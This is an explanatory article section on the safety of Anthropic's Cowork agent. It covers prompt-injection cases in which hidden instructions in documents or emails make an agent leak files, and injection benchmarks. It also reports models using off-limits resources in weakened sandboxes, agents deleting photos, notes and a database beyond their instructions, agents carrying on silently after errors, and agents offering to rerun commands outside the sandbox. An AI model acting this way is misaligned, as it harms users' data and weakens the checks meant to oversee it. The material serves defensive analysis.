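The October change also fits the principle badly. Anthropic recommends Claude Code in the desktop app to people who want new tasks to run only on their own computer. An office worker who follows this advice for privacy gives up Cowork, which Anthropic designed for people who can't read commands, and has to use a product meant for those who can. Anthropic would have better served people who want both privacy and a product designed for non-programmers by keeping the host-loop design as an option, once it had repaired that design's virtual machine.

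### Computer use

None of these designs isolates computer use, in which Claude takes screenshots to see what is on the screen, then clicks and types in the user's own apps. No sandbox separates Claude from those apps, because computer use is meant to let Claude work with them as the user would. Anthropic introduced the feature on 23 March 2026 as a research preview for Pro and Max users.

The folder limit doesn't apply either. Anthropic warns that Claude can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders through the apps a user approves, and that Cowork's protection against permanent deletion doesn't cover these actions. For example, if someone connects only a folder of receipts but also lets Claude use the computer's file manager, Claude could open Documents and drag a folder to the Trash, just as the user could.

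The main safeguard is that Claude asks for permission before it uses each app. The list of approved apps is therefore a second set of permissions, and it is harder to judge because users can't easily tell from an app's name which files it can open. The safeguard also has a small gap, because a link that Claude clicks in an approved app can open in another app that the user never approved.

Moving Cowork to the cloud didn't change this. A cloud session runs its code on a server but can still use the computer through the desktop app. On Team and Enterprise plans, computer use is in beta. It doesn't work in tasks started with the "Cowork" option, and it works in the merged version only if an owner turns it on. For individuals, the safest choice for file work is to leave computer use off. Claude can sort Downloads and build the expense sheet through the connected folder, where at least the folder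 limit and the deletion prompt apply.

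## Hidden instructions in documents and the loss of private files

The folder limit and the deletion prompt do little to stop a private file from reaching a stranger. The folder limit controls only which files the agent can open. Once Claude has opened a tax return in a connected folder, whether the contents leave depends on what else Claude can do, such as send an email or upload a file. Sending a copy doesn't delete anything, so the deletion prompt never appears. A backup, which can repair a badly sorted folder, can't retrieve a passport scan that someone else has already received.

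Two days after Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's files to a stranger through a permitted service, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. PromptArmor also said that another researcher had reported the underlying weakness in Anthropic's chat assistant before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged the weakness but not fixed it.

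Anthropic says the data leaked even though the sandbox worked perfectly. The files were in the connected folder, which the virtual machine doesn't protect.

### Two conditions for an attack

According to Anthropic's current safety guidance, prompt injection succeeds only if Claude can both read content from outside the user's trust boundary (the sources the user controls and considers safe) and take actions that could harm the user. The guidance also makes a weaker claim, that an attack becomes "more difficult" if either condition is missing.

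If a folder contains only the user's own notes and Claude has no internet access, the first condition isn't met because Claude reads nothing that anyone else wrote, though the second is met because Claude can damage the notes. Claude may still misunderstand a request and overwrite a file, but that would be a mistake rather than an attack.

This set-up is rarer than it sounds, because people paste text from web pages and emails into their notes, and hidden instructions from an earlier session can remain in a folder. Cutting off the internet also takes more than one setting. Cowork's network permissions cover the code that Claude runs, but not web search, web fetch (the tool that opens web pages) or connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as email.

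If the user then adds 40 receipts and a few reports from the web to the same folder, both conditions hold, because strangers wrote these documents. In a Hacker News discussion on launch day, Willison argued that if an agent can't communicate with the outside, the worst an injection can do is change files in the sandbox and corrupt the agent's answers. His example was an instruction to report sales in Germany as 10% lower than they were. A hidden line in a receipt could similarly put a false total in the expense sheet, and the user would find it only by comparing the sheet with the receipts. Another commenter pointed out that a PDF doesn't make people suspicious the way downloading a program does.

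The same folder is much more exposed if the agent also has email and web access. Anyone who knows the user's address can send the agent a message to read, so an attacker no longer has to wait for the user to download anything. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells Claude to transfer $1,000 to the sender. The agent can also send information out in several ways.

Anthropic treats Claude's write tools, such as those that run a command or delete a file, as riskier than its read tools, such as those that open an inbox. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply on the web, because opening a page also sends a request to the site. Anthropic therefore limits web fetch to search results and addresses the user has shared. This should stop a hidden instruction from sending Claude to any address the attacker chooses.

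Willison calls the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". He would remove the way to send data out, though he admits that this makes a general-purpose agent much less useful. The restriction matters little for many file tasks, such as having Claude make an expense sheet from 40 receipts, which it can do without email or the web.

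### Why a permitted address permits so much

An outbound network filter limits which internet addresses code in the sandbox can contact. Cowork's filter uses a list of permitted addresses. According to a user in the same discussion, at launch these were mostly package managers, the services from which programs download ready-made components. The list also had to include Anthropic's service, because Cowork can't work without it.

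A filter like this checks where a request is going, but not what the request does there. Suppose an office lets its agent contact a file-sharing site to download a client's brochure. The same permission covers uploads as well as downloads, for every account on the site, including one a stranger opened yesterday. Anthropic now thinks of each entry on the list as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function available at that address.

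Anthropic narrowed the permission for its own service so that the filter now passes a request only if it carries that session's token. A request made for someone else's account fails. Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer's program.

The fix seems sound for that one service, but Anthropic could make it because it runs the service and issues the tokens. It can't easily do the same for another company's file-sharing site. Its advice to extend internet access "only to sites you trust" is therefore incomplete, since a trustworthy company may still have an untrustworthy person among its millions of account holders. It is more useful to ask what a stranger with an account on the site could receive than whether the company can be trusted.

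A filter also helps when there is no attacker. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes an evaluation, published by Anthropic on 24 November, that tested whether six Claude models would use off-limits resources to finish routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8% of scenarios, and the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 in 0.6% to 1.6%. The models ran without the protections in Anthropic's products, so these rates don't measure how often this happens in everyday use. But Anthropic's documentation for managed agents reasonably states that a model's behaviour is not a security control, and it advises customers to allow only the connections they need and to review them regularly.

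### How often attacks succeed

No filter closes every route, so it matters how often a model follows hidden instructions. The security firm Gray Swan measures this with benchmarks in which attackers try to mislead a model. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed roughly 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier failures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Anthropic's most capable model at the time of Cowork's launch. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for two later models.

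| Model | Gray Swan test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | A benchmark of "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Opus 4.8 | IPI (indirect prompt injection) | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5 | IPI (indirect prompt injection) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 faced different tests, so Opus 4.8's worse result here doesn't show that it is less resistant. Opus 5 faced the same test as Opus 4.8 and did substantially better. On that test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

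Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), in which Anthropic publishes its test results, reports that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. The choice of model still matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it was controlling a screen.

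A 0.2% risk is small for one person with one suspicious document, but an attacker can send the same document to thousands of people. If the rate carried over to ordinary use, a document that 10,000 agents opened would mislead about 20 of them.

How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded in a coding test, about 14 times the rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. Safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. The model did much worse in a browser, which is one of the ways Cowork reaches the web.

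Opus 5 seems to have improved most where Opus 4.8 was weak. The Decoder reports in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but it doesn't rule out attacks that nobody has tried yet. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### What the tests leave out

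Some tests make the products look worse than they are because they leave out safeguards. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the safeguards it uses in production, and most of the Haiku 5.5 tests left them out too. In Cowork, Anthropic scans all untrusted content for likely injections before that content can affect what Claude does. A small, fast model, separate from the one that does the work, can do this scanning.

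Other omissions matter more to someone who gives an agent access to their Downloads folder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 covers adaptive attacks in coding, computer use and browser use, but none of these is quite the same as reading a folder of office documents. A success rate also doesn't measure the damage, because an attack that reaches a folder of recipes counts the same as one that reaches a folder of medical letters.

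The benchmarks mostly cover instructions that arrive in documents, web pages and other content, but a harmful instruction can also come through the user. In an internal Anthropic test in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Defences against injection offered little protection because they are designed to detect actions the user didn't ask for, and here the user had asked. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access work in this situation. Opus 5.5 may be no safer in this respect, since it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison.

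Microsoft has taken a different approach with a system called FIDES. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as using information flow control to prevent these attacks "deterministically", meaning by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. Information flow control generally means software tracks where data came from and restricts what a program may do with it. An agent that had opened a stranger's PDF might lose the ability to send email for the rest of the task. This rule wouldn't depend on anyone recognising the attack, but it would also block a harmless request to email a colleague a summary of the PDF.

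### Whether users can watch for attacks

Willison objected that it isn't fair to ask people who don't program to watch for suspicious actions. Felix Rieseberg, an Anthropic engineer, replied that Cowork ran in a virtual machine with only the user's chosen folders, and that there was much more to do. The virtual machine was meant to protect the rest of the disk, but Willison was worried about the files inside those folders.

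Another commenter defended the advice, arguing that only Max subscribers had access and that they were likely to be at least semi-technical. That defence no longer held four days later, when Anthropic extended Cowork to the Pro plan.

PromptArmor agreed with Willison. The firm said it had published its demonstration because ordinary users would find such attacks hard to detect, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. Anyone can keep passport scans out of a connected folder, so The Decoder overstated the problem when it argued that people can learn to spot phishing but have no way to defend themselves against these attacks. It is probably right that people can't notice an attack in progress, because the instructions may be invisible to a person who opens the document, and the harmful step may be one command among dozens.

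Anthropic has since accepted much of the objection, which is also why it isolates Cowork more strictly than Claude Code. In its current guidance, Anthropic keeps the line about suspicious actions but also tells users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command". It advises them instead to check whether Claude is opening files or websites they didn't mention and whether the task is growing beyond their request, and to stop the task if something feels wrong.

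These are much better questions, because someone who has never seen a command line can answer them. But the user still has to be watching at the right moment, and sending a file can take seconds. Anthropic warns that Claude could act on hidden instructions before the user notices. Checking afterwards may not help much either, because a successful theft appears in the log only as an authorised request that worked.

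Anthropic nevertheless holds users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including the data it accesses. This is hard to reconcile with the admission that users can't check each command. Holding them responsible is fairer for choices they make before a task starts, such as which folder to connect and whether to link an email account. If Claude can reach only a separate folder of receipts, and no email, the user doesn't have to recognise an attack to limit it. A hidden instruction in one receipt could still lead Claude to falsify the expense sheet or expose the other 39 receipts, but Claude couldn't reach the passport scan in Downloads.

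## The deleted family photographs and what can be undone

An agent can also lose files when nobody is attacking it. On 7 February 2026, less than four weeks after Anthropic released Cowork, the investor Nick Davidov asked it to organise his wife's desktop. According to his post on X, quoted in The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, Cowork asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, which he gave. While trying to rename something, it then deleted a folder with all the photographs his wife had taken on her camera in 15 years, including pictures of their children and of friends' weddings.

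Davidov's request was a normal one. Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop*, a page of suggested uses, tells users to give Cowork access to a cluttered desktop "and walk away". Davidov also had experience with AI. dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* reports that his venture capital fund had already replaced its analysts with AI agents.

He couldn't find the photographs in the Trash, and iCloud, Apple's online storage service, had already synced the new folder structure. His wife didn't use Time Machine, the Mac's backup program, and recovery software found nothing on the disk. Finally he called Apple, which pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he watched it load tens of thousands of files.

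All of this rests on Davidov's own account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes it as an allegation and lists a single news report, NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. That report says that over 15,000 photos were lost and that Time Machine failed, but Davidov, the better source on this point, wrote that his wife didn't have Time Machine. The two photo counts don't necessarily conflict, since iCloud may have restored more than the one folder. His story is believable, partly because he posted the agent's admission and was just as quick to report that the photographs were coming back.

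### The approved category and the deleted path

In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, Landymore quotes the admission from Davidov's screenshot. The agent's script had run `rm -rf` on the existing `photos` folder, which the agent took for "a separate empty folder". `rm` removes files, `-r` includes everything inside a folder, and `-f` stops the command from asking for confirmation. The full command does roughly what `rmdir /s /q` did to Tassos's drive.

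An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, but this one suggests a possible cause. A Mac normally treats `Photos` and `photos` as the same folder, while Linux, which runs inside Cowork's virtual machine, normally treats them as two. A script written for Linux could create `Photos`, treat `photos` as an empty leftover and delete it, even though both names referred to the same folder. This is a guess, but it would explain how a rename turned into a deletion.

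Whatever the cause, Davidov had approved deleting temporary Office files, but the script deleted a folder by its path. Temporary Office files are easy to recognise. Word, for example, creates small hidden files whose names begin with `~$` while a document is open. A program could have checked whether `photos` contained only such files before removing it, but apparently none did.

Isolation could not have prevented the loss, because Davidov had connected the desktop folder. The same script could still do this damage in a local session on a Team or Enterprise plan, but a cloud session would run it on copies of the files.

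### What it takes to undo each change

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents, mostly coding agents, misusing their access to files. In 207 of these, the agent had done harm or somebody had demonstrated an attack. Writing (such as replacing a file's contents) accounted for 44% of the 207, deletion for 39%, and leaked secrets for 17%.

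Among cases with a known outcome, 40% involved a permanent loss, total or partial, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people rarely complain publicly about a file they got back in a minute. But most of these users were programmers. Office workers rarely use version control, so they might recover less.

How hard a change is to undo depends mainly on whether the old contents still exist somewhere.

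| Operation | What the user may lose | How to undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move | The old location | Move the file back, using a record of where it was |
| Rename | The old name | Rename the file, using a record of the old name |
| Overwrite | The earlier contents | Restore an earlier version from version history, a backup or a snapshot |
| Format conversion | Details that the new format can't store | Go back to the original, if the agent kept it |
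| Removal of duplicates | Any differences between the files | Copy the remaining file, if the two really were identical |
| Permanent deletion | The whole file | Restore it from a backup, a snapshot or a service that keeps deleted files |

Moves and renames are easy to reverse if the agent keeps a record of them. If it saves a list of every old and new path before it sorts the 600 files in Downloads, a short script can put them all back. Without the list, the user has the tedious job of working out that `2026-03-14 Taxi.pdf` used to be `scan0047.pdf`, and may not remember which folder it came from. It helps to ask for the list at the start.

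A move or rename can also overwrite a file. Suppose two of the 40 receipts are for taxi rides on the same day, and the script gives both the same name. Many programs will replace one file with the other unless the script checks for this. The user can catch the loss by counting the receipts, because the folder will then hold 39.

Converting a file to another format produces a new file, which may lack some of what was in the original. A spreadsheet saved in the plain CSV format, for example, loses its formulas and all but one of its sheets, and converting it back doesn't restore them. The agent should therefore keep the originals until the user has looked at the results.

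Removing duplicates is safe if the program compares the full contents of the files, but much less safe if it compares only their names, sizes or appearance. Two files called `contract.docx` could be the draft and the signed version, and an edited photograph can look almost the same as the original.

The agent may also do something other than what the user asked. Zhong and colleagues cite reports of agents deleting files that users had asked them to archive or rename, which is close to what happened to Davidov. A user therefore can't judge the risk only from the wording of the request.

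### Trash, sync, version history, backups and snapshots

The Trash, iCloud and a second disk protect against different accidents, though many people would call files in any of them "backed up".

When somebody deletes a file in the Finder, the Mac's file manager, the file moves to a holding folder called the Trash. The command `rm` skips this step, as does `rmdir` on Windows, so you usually can't recover files from the Trash if a script deleted them.

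Sync keeps the same files on several devices, which protects them if a laptop is lost. But it also copies deletions, so Davidov's wife could have had the desktop synced to five devices and still lost the folder from all of them.

The photographs could be recovered because the service keeps deleted files for a limited time. The user has to notice the loss before that time runs out. Mint's *Claude AI nearly erases 15 years of photos* reports that Davidov was relieved the agent had admitted the error immediately, since the recovery option could otherwise have expired before he knew. He was fairly lucky in this, because in 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

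Version history keeps earlier contents of each file, so it can repair overwriting too. In November 2026, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to update page numbers in some old notes and then went to lunch, according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes, though the job didn't require deleting anything. Baude restored the files through Dropbox, an online storage service that keeps old versions.

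A backup is a separate copy that doesn't immediately change whenever the original does. Time Machine, for example, keeps older versions of a Mac's files, usually on an external disk. A backup like this is the most dependable of the usual protections for a photo library, because the user doesn't have to notice the loss within 30 days.

A snapshot records the state of a folder or disk at one moment. It is quick to make and restore, but it often sits on the same disk as the files, so a broken disk destroys both. An agent with enough access can also delete it. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Code wiped a developer's online database, which held 2.5 years of records, and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, helped restore the data within about a day.

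A backup copy is much more useful if the agent can't reach it. Cross (2026) makes this point in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* about Baude, whose old file versions were stored at Dropbox, where Claude couldn't reach them. An external backup disk loses this advantage if the user adds it as a folder the agent can access.

The developer who lost his database now plans to test regularly whether he can restore it. Home users can do a simpler test before they connect a folder to an agent. They can put an unimportant file in the folder, wait for the backup to run, delete the file, empty the Trash and try to restore the file from the backup.

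### Cowork's deletion prompt

Cowork now shows a prompt before a permanent deletion, but Anthropic doesn't say in its safety guidance when it introduced this. Davidov's post shows that on 7 February Cowork asked for permission to delete, but the request may have come from the app or been a question the model wrote in the conversation.

An app can block every deletion until the user clicks "Allow", but a question from the model doesn't stop it from writing a script that deletes files anyway. If the prompt already existed in its current form when the photographs were deleted, it didn't prevent the loss.

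The permission prompt might not prevent the same loss today. According to Anthropic, the user must select "Allow" before Claude can perform "deletion tasks", which could mean that one click permits deletion in general. If so, someone who agreed to delete temporary files would again be permitting the deletion of the photographs. The app would be safer if it listed the files, with their number and total size, and the click permitted deleting only those. Most people would allow the deletion of 12 temporary files but would stop if they saw 15,000 photographs on the list.

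Showing the command would help much less. Anthropic uses `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` as an example of a command that non-technical workers shouldn't have to judge. The command deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in a folder and its subfolders, which is close to what Davidov thought he was approving.

Besides computer use, the prompt probably also doesn't cover overwriting, such as saving an empty spreadsheet over a full one. This may be the more serious gap for office work, because harmful writes outnumbered deletions in Zhong and colleagues' reports.

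Anthropic's safety guidance advises keeping backups but mentions no other way to undo a finished task. Davidov advised against letting Cowork "touch anything that is hard to repair". This is a good rule for now, though it excludes a lot of what people want help with.

### Folders that refuse deletion

Cowork has a mount mode that lets an agent read and write files but not delete them, and it would probably have saved the photographs. When the script ran `rm -rf photos`, the mount would have blocked the deletion and the agent would have received an error. The agent would then have had to leave the folder alone or ask for help.

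This design is strong because it blocks the effect, whichever command causes it. A filter that looks for dangerous commands has to recognise all of them. Zhong and colleagues point out that to prevent deletion, such a filter would have to block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, a function in the Python language and countless alternatives.

A careful no-delete mode on a mount like this would also block renaming a file to a name that another file already has, because that can destroy the other file without any command to delete it. Ordinary overwriting is harder to forbid, because an agent has to change a file's contents to edit a document.

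People also turn protections off when a job requires deletion. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. It would be better to leave the protection on and have the agent move unwanted files into a folder called "To delete", which the user can then check and empty by hand.

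### Working on a copy and reviewing the changes

The simplest stronger safeguard needs no new software. The user duplicates the folder, gives the agent access only to the duplicate, checks its work, and then replaces the original with the duplicate. On recent Macs, a duplicate on the same disk takes up almost no extra space at first because the system stores only later differences, a technique called copy-on-write.

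A copy can contain links that lead back to the real files. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. According to Cross, the user had told it to change only a test copy, but the agent misjudged where the copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows link from one folder to another. If this is right, the instruction was clear but the copy wasn't separate from the real files. Connecting only the copy helps if the app also doesn't follow links out of it.

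Zhong and colleagues built a system, YoloFS, that does the copying and comparing automatically. It sits between the agent's commands and the disk, and works like this:

1. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the changed version separately and leaves the original as it was.
2. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but keeps it on the disk.
3. After each command, YoloFS gives the agent a list of the files that changed, and the agent can return to an earlier state.
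4. At the end, the user sees which files the agent has added, changed, renamed or deleted.
5. The user accepts the changes or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Holding changes back like this is called staging. In Davidov's case, the final list would have shown the `photos` folder among the deletions, and he could have rejected the changes without knowing what `rm -rf` means. The list lets the user compare what they approved with what the script did, a comparison that was missing in February.

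The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small programming projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a tool for checking code also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8.

In the remaining 3 cases, Claude accepted the changes as part of the job. One installation script overwrote the project's settings, and Claude judged the result "safe and expected". The originals were still on the disk, so a user could have rejected the changes. This is a good argument for leaving the last decision to a person, since an agent that misunderstands a task is likely to approve the resulting changes.

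On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed user input an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. A program stood in for the user in these tests, so the results don't show how carefully people would review a list of changes. A list of 600 renames with one deletion in the middle would be easy to approve by mistake, so software for office workers should probably put deletions and overwrites at the top. A list of files also can't show that a total in the expense sheet is wrong.

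Speed is not much of an obstacle. Reading and writing a large file through YoloFS was within about 2% of normal speed. OverlayFS, an older Linux system that people also use for staging, was up to 23% slower in the same test. OverlayFS also copies a file's entire contents when a program renames it, which would be a nuisance when renaming thousands of photographs. YoloFS records only the new name.

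The main limit is that YoloFS runs on Linux, and the researchers connected it to programmers' agents. Most people with a messy desktop use a Mac or Windows, so they would have to wait for Apple, Microsoft or the makers of the agents to build something similar.

### Automatic snapshots and rollback

Snapshots let an agent change the files directly while keeping those changes reversible. The system records the state of the sandbox before or after each step, and if something goes wrong, it returns the sandbox to a recorded state, which is called rollback. This suits people who don't want to approve a list of changes at the end, but they have to notice the problem themselves.

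Saving everything after each step would be slow, so recent systems try to save less. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that records only what changed in files and memory since the previous step. *Planarian* (2026) tests a system that takes a snapshot after every command the agent runs and every file tool it uses. On nine system-administration tasks, this added 1% to the running time, compared with 20% for full snapshots. On 16 software-building tasks, it added less than 3%, compared with 59%.

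*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports a larger slowdown for its own design, 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. Even that delay seems acceptable for tidying a folder. If one script sorts all 600 files in Downloads, the user might wait two extra seconds to be able to undo it.

Some undo functions cover less than their name suggests. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that logs each change it makes with its own file tools, along with the file's earlier contents. The log in memory holds the last 50 operations, so sorting Downloads with those tools would exceed the limit 12 times over. If a script deleted a folder, the log would not record the deletion. OpenDev can also restore files from a snapshot in Git, the version control program.

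Rollback can also destroy good work. Suppose an agent sorts a folder on Monday, and the user writes two letters in it on Tuesday and notices on Wednesday that the sorting went wrong. Returning the whole folder to its state before the sorting removes the letters. *EvoUndo* (2026) counts this loss of valid later changes as a failure in its tests, even when the rollback restores the old state perfectly.

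*NaSh* (2025) proposes letting users undo one operation and keep the later ones. This would save the letters, but it can leave files that no longer match each other. If the agent renamed the receipts on Monday and the expense sheet lists them by their new names, undoing only the renaming makes every file name in the sheet wrong.

A rollback also has to update the agent's context, which is the text it is working from. Otherwise the context still describes a sorted folder, and the agent's next script may look for files that are no longer there. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the context together with the files, and keeps information from the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else.

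There is still little research on undoing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and stored state, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. The survey is mainly about what agents remember, so it may miss systems that deal with ordinary files.

### Sent messages and disclosed data

Restoring a snapshot of a folder can't unsend an email. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* makes this point about requests to outside services in general. At best, software can take a second action that reverses the first, such as shutting down a server that the agent rented by mistake. Some actions can't be reversed this way. A user who sends the wrong attachment can ask the recipient to delete it, but can't make them do so.

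*L3M* (2026) sorts an agent's tools by what the system can undo. The system saves a file's contents before a file tool changes them, so it can restore the old version. It can't undo opening a web page or sending code to another server, but it groups these actions with file changes if the agent may contact only named addresses. That restriction limits where data can go, but a user who takes the group's label to mean "reversible" would wrongly believe that both actions can be undone.

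Disclosure has the same problem. Someone whose password leaks can change it, but they can't change the contents of a medical letter. Because undo can't reverse the reading of a private file, YoloFS asks the user before a command opens a file outside the permitted folders.

For email, the closest equivalent to staging is a draft. The agent writes the message and attaches the expense sheet, and the user checks the address and the attachment before sending the email.

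## Approval prompts and automatic approval

An approval prompt, like a draft email, prevents a mistake only if the user reads it before clicking. There is now some evidence on how carefully people read these prompts, mostly from Anthropic, which has published figures on how programmers use Claude Code.

Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it gave a newer figure of 97%. It also found that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

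### What a 93% approval rate shows

Neither figure proves much by itself. Suppose 95 of every 100 requests are harmless. Someone who read every request and never made a mistake would approve 95%, which is more than users approved in the first count, while someone who clicked "Allow" without reading would approve 100%. We can't tell careful users from careless ones by their approval rate unless we also know how many requests they should have refused. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

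An experiment in the same August post is much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even early in a session about five in six testers did not refuse the command.

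The testers knew the study was evaluating them, though not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects. People probably click faster when their own work isn't at risk, so real users may do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do several times better for prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't include enough information for the user to decide (some reports involved both).

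### Fewer prompts and more interruptions

One remedy is to prompt the user less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that a sandbox for Claude Code reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to go beyond the sandbox's limits, so the remaining prompts should more often be worth reading.

Sandboxing could reduce prompts less elsewhere, since Anthropic measured the reduction on its own staff. Sandboxes can also create prompts. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that offered to rerun a command without the sandbox after it had blocked ordinary work. Repeated offers like this push people to turn the sandbox off.

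Many users reduce the number of prompts themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from an Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

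Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also warns that this style of supervision only works for people technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent strays from the task.

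### A deletion command in plain language

Office workers often can't do this. Anthropic's example of a command for deleting temporary files, `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, has three parts:

- `find .` searches the current folder and every folder inside it.
- `-name "*.tmp"` selects names that end in `.tmp`. The asterisk stands for any text.
- `-exec rm {} \;` deletes each match.

Even with this translation, users would struggle to give a good answer. The dot means "the current folder", but users can't tell from the command which folder that is. They would also need to know whether any of their programs keeps something important in a `.tmp` file. Even a change as small as replacing `"*.tmp"` with `"*.t*"` would make the command also delete `notes.txt` and any scans saved as `.tif` images.

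Professional testers in a coding study caught about one dangerous command in seven, and people who can't read commands would probably do worse. But many of Cowork's requests are for other things, such as using a connector to reach an email account. Anyone can judge whether to send a particular message to a particular person if the prompt clearly shows the message and the recipient. The figures from Claude Code may therefore overstate how well non-programmers judge commands and understate how well they judge emails.

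### Readable prompts for people who don't program

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested prompts that described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. None of the 113 participants had a professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, such as dealing with email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading recent bank transactions and buying a $25 lounge pass.

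Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. For a second group, a model automatically approved 8 harmless actions and left the other 10, including all 7 that overreached, for users to decide on. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. A third group first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. This group blocked only about 40%.

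All three groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. Plain wording probably helped, but their test was also easier in one respect, because more than a third of the actions were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the first group approved and many travellers would welcome.

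Other approvals are harder to excuse. About a third of the same group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete, and about a third let it read private messages. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people noticeably more careful, although 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue.

Participants in the third group, who wrote rules in advance, chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed those decisions until the prompts came, when they approved two-thirds of the overreach. People in all three groups still reported a high degree of control.

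The simulated day took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or files, so it can't show how people behave after months with an agent. But *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also studied 12 people's everyday use of AI and found that lapses in oversight often happen without the user realising. People may therefore not notice when they need to pay more attention.

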